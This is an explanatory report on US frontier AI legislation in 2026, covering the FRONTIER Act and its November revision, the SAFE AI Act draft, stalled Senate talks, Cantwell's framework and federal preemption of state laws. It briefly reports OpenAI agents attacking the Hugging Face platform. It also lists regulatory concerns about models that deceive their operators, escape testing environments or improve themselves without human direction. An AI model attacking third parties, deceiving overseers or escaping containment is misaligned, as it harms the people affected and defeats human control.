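The narrower clause still won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the bill, and Trahan said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that her office had worked with the group on its concerns. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the revision for "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favourable. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass.

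The sponsors defend keeping some preemption by arguing that developers need one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Bullock's main complaint has less force against this version, because the override now roughly matches the subjects the federal law would regulate. But the override would still stop states from going further on those subjects.

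### One incident under a ceiling and a floor

Whether a federal bill overrides state laws or sets a minimum matters for incident reporting. Suppose the FRONTIER Act is fully in force and, at 9 a.m. on 1 March, a large developer learns enough to reasonably believe that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. The theft is a critical safety incident under the bill, so the developer must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. New York also allows 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. For simplicity, assume that the theft is reportable under both state laws and that all three reporting periods start at the same moment.

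| Report owed to | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | Federal floor if New York later chose 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York | None | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| California | None | 16 March | 16 March |

Under the ceiling, the company would have to file one report. Both states could still see it if their attorneys general opted in, and California would learn of the theft 12 days before its own deadline. Under the floor, the company would have to file three reports, but if the states accepted the same document, it could send that document to everyone by 4 March and meet every deadline. At today's deadlines, a floor would add some paperwork but would not require the company to report any sooner.

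The difference grows if a state wants to go further. If New York cut its limit to 24 hours, the company would have to report there by the morning of 2 March under a floor, but the change would have no effect under a ceiling. Likewise, if a state required reports of an incident outside the federal definition, the company would have to report it to that state under a floor, but would not have to report it to anyone under a ceiling.

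If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have only 24 hours after discovering it to tell law enforcement. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that reported the theft on the morning of 9 March, five days late, could owe up to $5 million in federal penalties. If the bill only set a minimum, the company could owe state penalties as well.

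### Trahan's November revision

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with parts referred to other committees. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Trahan and Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat behind the GUARDRAILS Act, led a letter on 16 September asking House leaders for an urgent response. Seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte, signed it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The signers called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. They did not ask leaders to choose one bill.

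Trahan then changed her own bill. On 19 November, her office released an updated section-by-section summary and said that full text would follow, according to a notice from Targeted News Service. The office does not appear to have published that text by early December, so the details may still change. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revision, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) for the newsletter Transformer.

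The biggest change is that the revision would not preempt stronger state laws. In the reporting example, federal law would set a minimum for the company instead of a ceiling, and New York could shorten its deadline at any time. The revision addresses Bullock's objection to preemption much more fully than the July bill did.

The revision also covers corrective orders and the assignment of evaluators, both weak points in July. A corrective order can require a developer to fix a problem, whereas an IVO could only recommend a fix. If developers no longer chose their evaluators, IVOs would have less incentive to please them, though how much less would depend on who assigns the evaluators and who pays them.

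Other criticisms still apply. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. It also still relies on private IVOs, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to start the work. A floor makes the lack of standards less worrying, since states could adopt their own, but it would give developers less of the uniformity that the July sponsors promised.

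### The SAFE AI Act

On the same day as Trahan's revision, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The outlined bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority. The three sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

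The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government considerably more power than Trahan's revision, though both would let it block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, Hashim and colleagues report. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

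The draft goes furthest on AI systems that help build their successors. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what inputs are used to develop them. The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Trahan's July bill would allow such work to be stopped only after the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

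Using government evaluators would answer the objection that no private market is ready, but the government would have to recruit them. The emergency halting power would begin almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem given the pace of AI progress. Private evaluators might not be much faster, since the July FRONTIER Act could take about as long to start its first IVO assessments.

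Stronger federal powers also make it more important for the law to state that federal standards are a minimum. If federal evaluators found that a model met those standards, its developer could argue that a state ban on it obstructed Congress's goals. That argument would be weak under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets no pass mark. The SAFE AI Act would therefore need a savings clause that preserves state decisions about individual models as well as stricter state rules on reporting and audits.

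Both November proposals have less Republican backing than the July bill, which had three Republican sponsors. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan's revision has none so far. Both proposals are weeks old, so it is too early to say how many Republicans would accept a federal law that lets states go further.

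## What are senators negotiating, and what could become law in 2027?

In September 2026 three senators tried to write a frontier AI bill that both parties could support. It would have made developers responsible for guarding against catastrophes, given the government power to block unsafe models, and stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws. The talks stalled at the end of the month without a bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which should put Maria Cantwell back in charge of the Senate Commerce Committee. She has her own AI framework. A new law will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either President Trump's consent or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

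### The September talks

The negotiators were Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September, so the known terms come mostly from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters.

The main proposal was a "duty of care". In ordinary negligence law, this is an obligation to take reasonable precautions, and a court usually decides whether someone met it only after an injury. The senators wanted a duty that officials could check before an injury. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the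 commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. If "reasonable" meant matching the rest of the industry, a developer could comply with weak safeguards as long as its rivals' were no better. A fixed list of required tests would be stricter, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

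The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power officials would have. Much would depend on whether officials needed a judge's order to block a release. If they did, the company could release the model while the case went on. If they could act alone, as they could under the emergency power in the House's FRONTIER Act, the model would stay off the market until the company won.

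The bill would also have barred states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. This override would be far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it would probably affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, which require developers to assess these dangers. Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Cantwell wanted models tested for cyberattacks as well. If the override covered the same risks as the federal duty, states could not regulate any risk that Democrats added to the bill.

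### Where the talks broke down

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, who was not one of the three negotiators, had posted her concerns on X.

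The main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to examine the most powerful models, and Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz favoured a role for "independent judges" and wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

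The senators also had little time. The House planned to sit for one week before the 3 November elections, and the Senate for three. Cruz had cancelled a markup (the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill) before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told them that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. In early October Thune was still working on a bill, and Roll Call reported that Cantwell was not involved in negotiating it. Any bill the three introduce this year will face the same early January deadline as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

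Ed Markey, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were not among the negotiators either. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for their own bill. They had criticized industry-led evaluations, so they would probably side with Cantwell on who should do the testing. Markey seems more likely to object to the override, because he campaigned against the moratorium. But the September proposal, unlike the moratorium, offered federal duties in exchange, so his vote on it can't be predicted from his record alone.

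### How Cantwell's position changed

Cantwell supported a federal standard throughout 2026, but at first she did not propose a compulsory one. In January she said that Congress had to find the "right balance" with state consumer laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who spoke at the same event, was more willing to limit the states and would accommodate only "narrow areas of state concern", such as laws on deepfakes.

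On 26 February, Cantwell and Young joined John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn in introducing the Future of AI Innovation Act, MeriTalk reported. The bill would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and have it develop voluntary guidelines, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. It would also set up testing programmes with the national laboratories.

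In March, after the White House released its legislative framework, Cantwell said she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". She had met Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to discuss the administration's plans, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). She said the framework identified "key areas to address" but did not endorse its provisions.

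Cantwell's demands had hardened by the summer. At a hearing a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, she said that federal experts must lead the testing of frontier models and criticised proposals for "self-certification". A witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, agreed and pointed out that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. The exchange appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

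### Cantwell's October framework

On 7 October Cantwell published six principles for legislation and executive action. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) puts the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, in charge of writing enforceable standards. They would apply to AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through:

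- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control
- automated self-improvement, and agents that escape secure testing environments

Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review, and open-source models would have their own standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent auditor confirmed that it met the standards.

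The audit makes Cantwell's plan much stricter than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let cooperating developers release a model whatever the tests found. The plan also differs greatly from the voluntary guidelines she proposed in February.

Government and outside experts would both keep testing models. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security specialists might examine whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape their testing environments. This split could help settle the September dispute, because outside evaluators would do some of the testing but not the most sensitive tests.

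Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which Roll Call explains as a model working on itself or other models without a human telling it to. The framework also covers children's use of AI, worker training, AI defences against cyberattacks and the use of AI in "consequential decisions". The aide said the framework could become more than one bill.

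The biggest gap is enforcement. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, but that senators would work out the details as they wrote the legislation. NIST has little experience policing companies, because its main work is measurement and voluntary standards. The audit rule also cannot work until the standards exist, so Congress would have to decide whether developers may release models in the meantime. Depending on that decision, a long wait for the standards would either leave the public unprotected or keep new models off the market.

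Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained that most frontier AI proposals stop at principles, which "seldom make for useful legislative text". That criticism fits Cantwell's framework, especially on state law. None of its six principles is about the states, and because it has no legislative text, it has neither a preemption clause nor a savings clause. Cantwell's remarks in January and her earlier criticism of "overly broad" preemption suggest that she would accept some limits on state law, but she has not said which state frontier AI rules, if any, she would give up.

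### The Cato Institute's objection

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". He argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

Cantwell said in January that a federal standard has to leave room for state consumer laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already taken a firmer position, arguing that states should keep "full authority to legislate" until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. Implementation matters because if Congress preempted state law on the day it passed Cantwell's framework, developers could be free of state rules for months or years before NIST finished the federal ones.

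Londono is right that a federal law that left every state law in place would not give developers a single set of rules. But his argument does not rule out delaying preemption until the federal standards and audits are working. State laws would stay in force until then, and developers would get uniform rules afterward. Some Democrats would still refuse, because once preemption began, states could not respond if the federal standards turned out to be weak.

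### What the White House wants

The White House wants one national rule, and its March framework was its latest attempt to get one. It has shown much less interest in making that rule demanding. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an executive order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In October the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

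These arrangements may be less voluntary than they look. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company that must satisfy officials under unpublished rules might prefer a statute, because the company would then at least know the test and be able to appeal.

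Trump has given little sign that he wants an AI bill. On 14 September he said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this to mean Trump would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Thune sounded more willing the same day, saying that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

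### What could pass in 2027

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. In March, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to pass a national AI framework, according to AI & Tech Brief. From January, Democrats will need Republican votes. With a majority of 53, for example, they would need seven. Budget reconciliation would avoid the 60-vote rule, but a reconciliation bill could probably only pay for government testers, not require a company to pass an audit.

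Even 60 Senate votes would not be enough if Trump vetoed the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it by taking no action for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session.

The Democratic majorities will still change what Congress considers. Cantwell, instead of Cruz, would decide which bills the Commerce Committee takes up. In the House, Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act. AI & Tech Brief reported in March that House Democratic leaders, including Hakeem Jeffries of New York, were highly sceptical of the White House framework. A bill that broadly preempted state law would therefore struggle in both chambers.

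Democrats must also settle which committee will handle AI legislation. Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, a panel the Senate would create specifically for that subject. The resolution creating it would determine whether it could send bills to the full Senate. If it could, it would compete with Cantwell's committee. The chairs of existing committees would more easily accept a panel that only investigated AI while their committees wrote the laws, but that arrangement might add months of hearings before anyone drafted a bill.

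A bill like the Future of AI Innovation Act would probably be the easiest to pass. It has sponsors from both parties, and the Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024. Its voluntary guidelines also fit the White House's approach. It would give the government's AI centre a firmer legal basis but impose no new safety duties on developers.

Enforceable duties would be much harder to enact. Trump has shown little interest in new rules, and Democrats have refused preemption without them, so each side would have to accept something it has resisted. The most plausible deal, similar to the September proposal, would require testing and create a power to block dangerous models, in return for overriding state laws only on the same catastrophic risks. Democrats could also attach it to the annual defence bill, as House Republicans tried with preemption in 2025, because that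 bill is politically difficult for a president to veto. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

If Congress does nothing, the state frontier laws stay in force, which gives Democrats a reason to hold out for better terms. Supporters of a uniform rule get no such benefit from delay, although the Justice Department can keep challenging state laws in court. But the state laws do not create a federal power to stop a dangerous model, so Democrats who want that power soon also have a reason to compromise.
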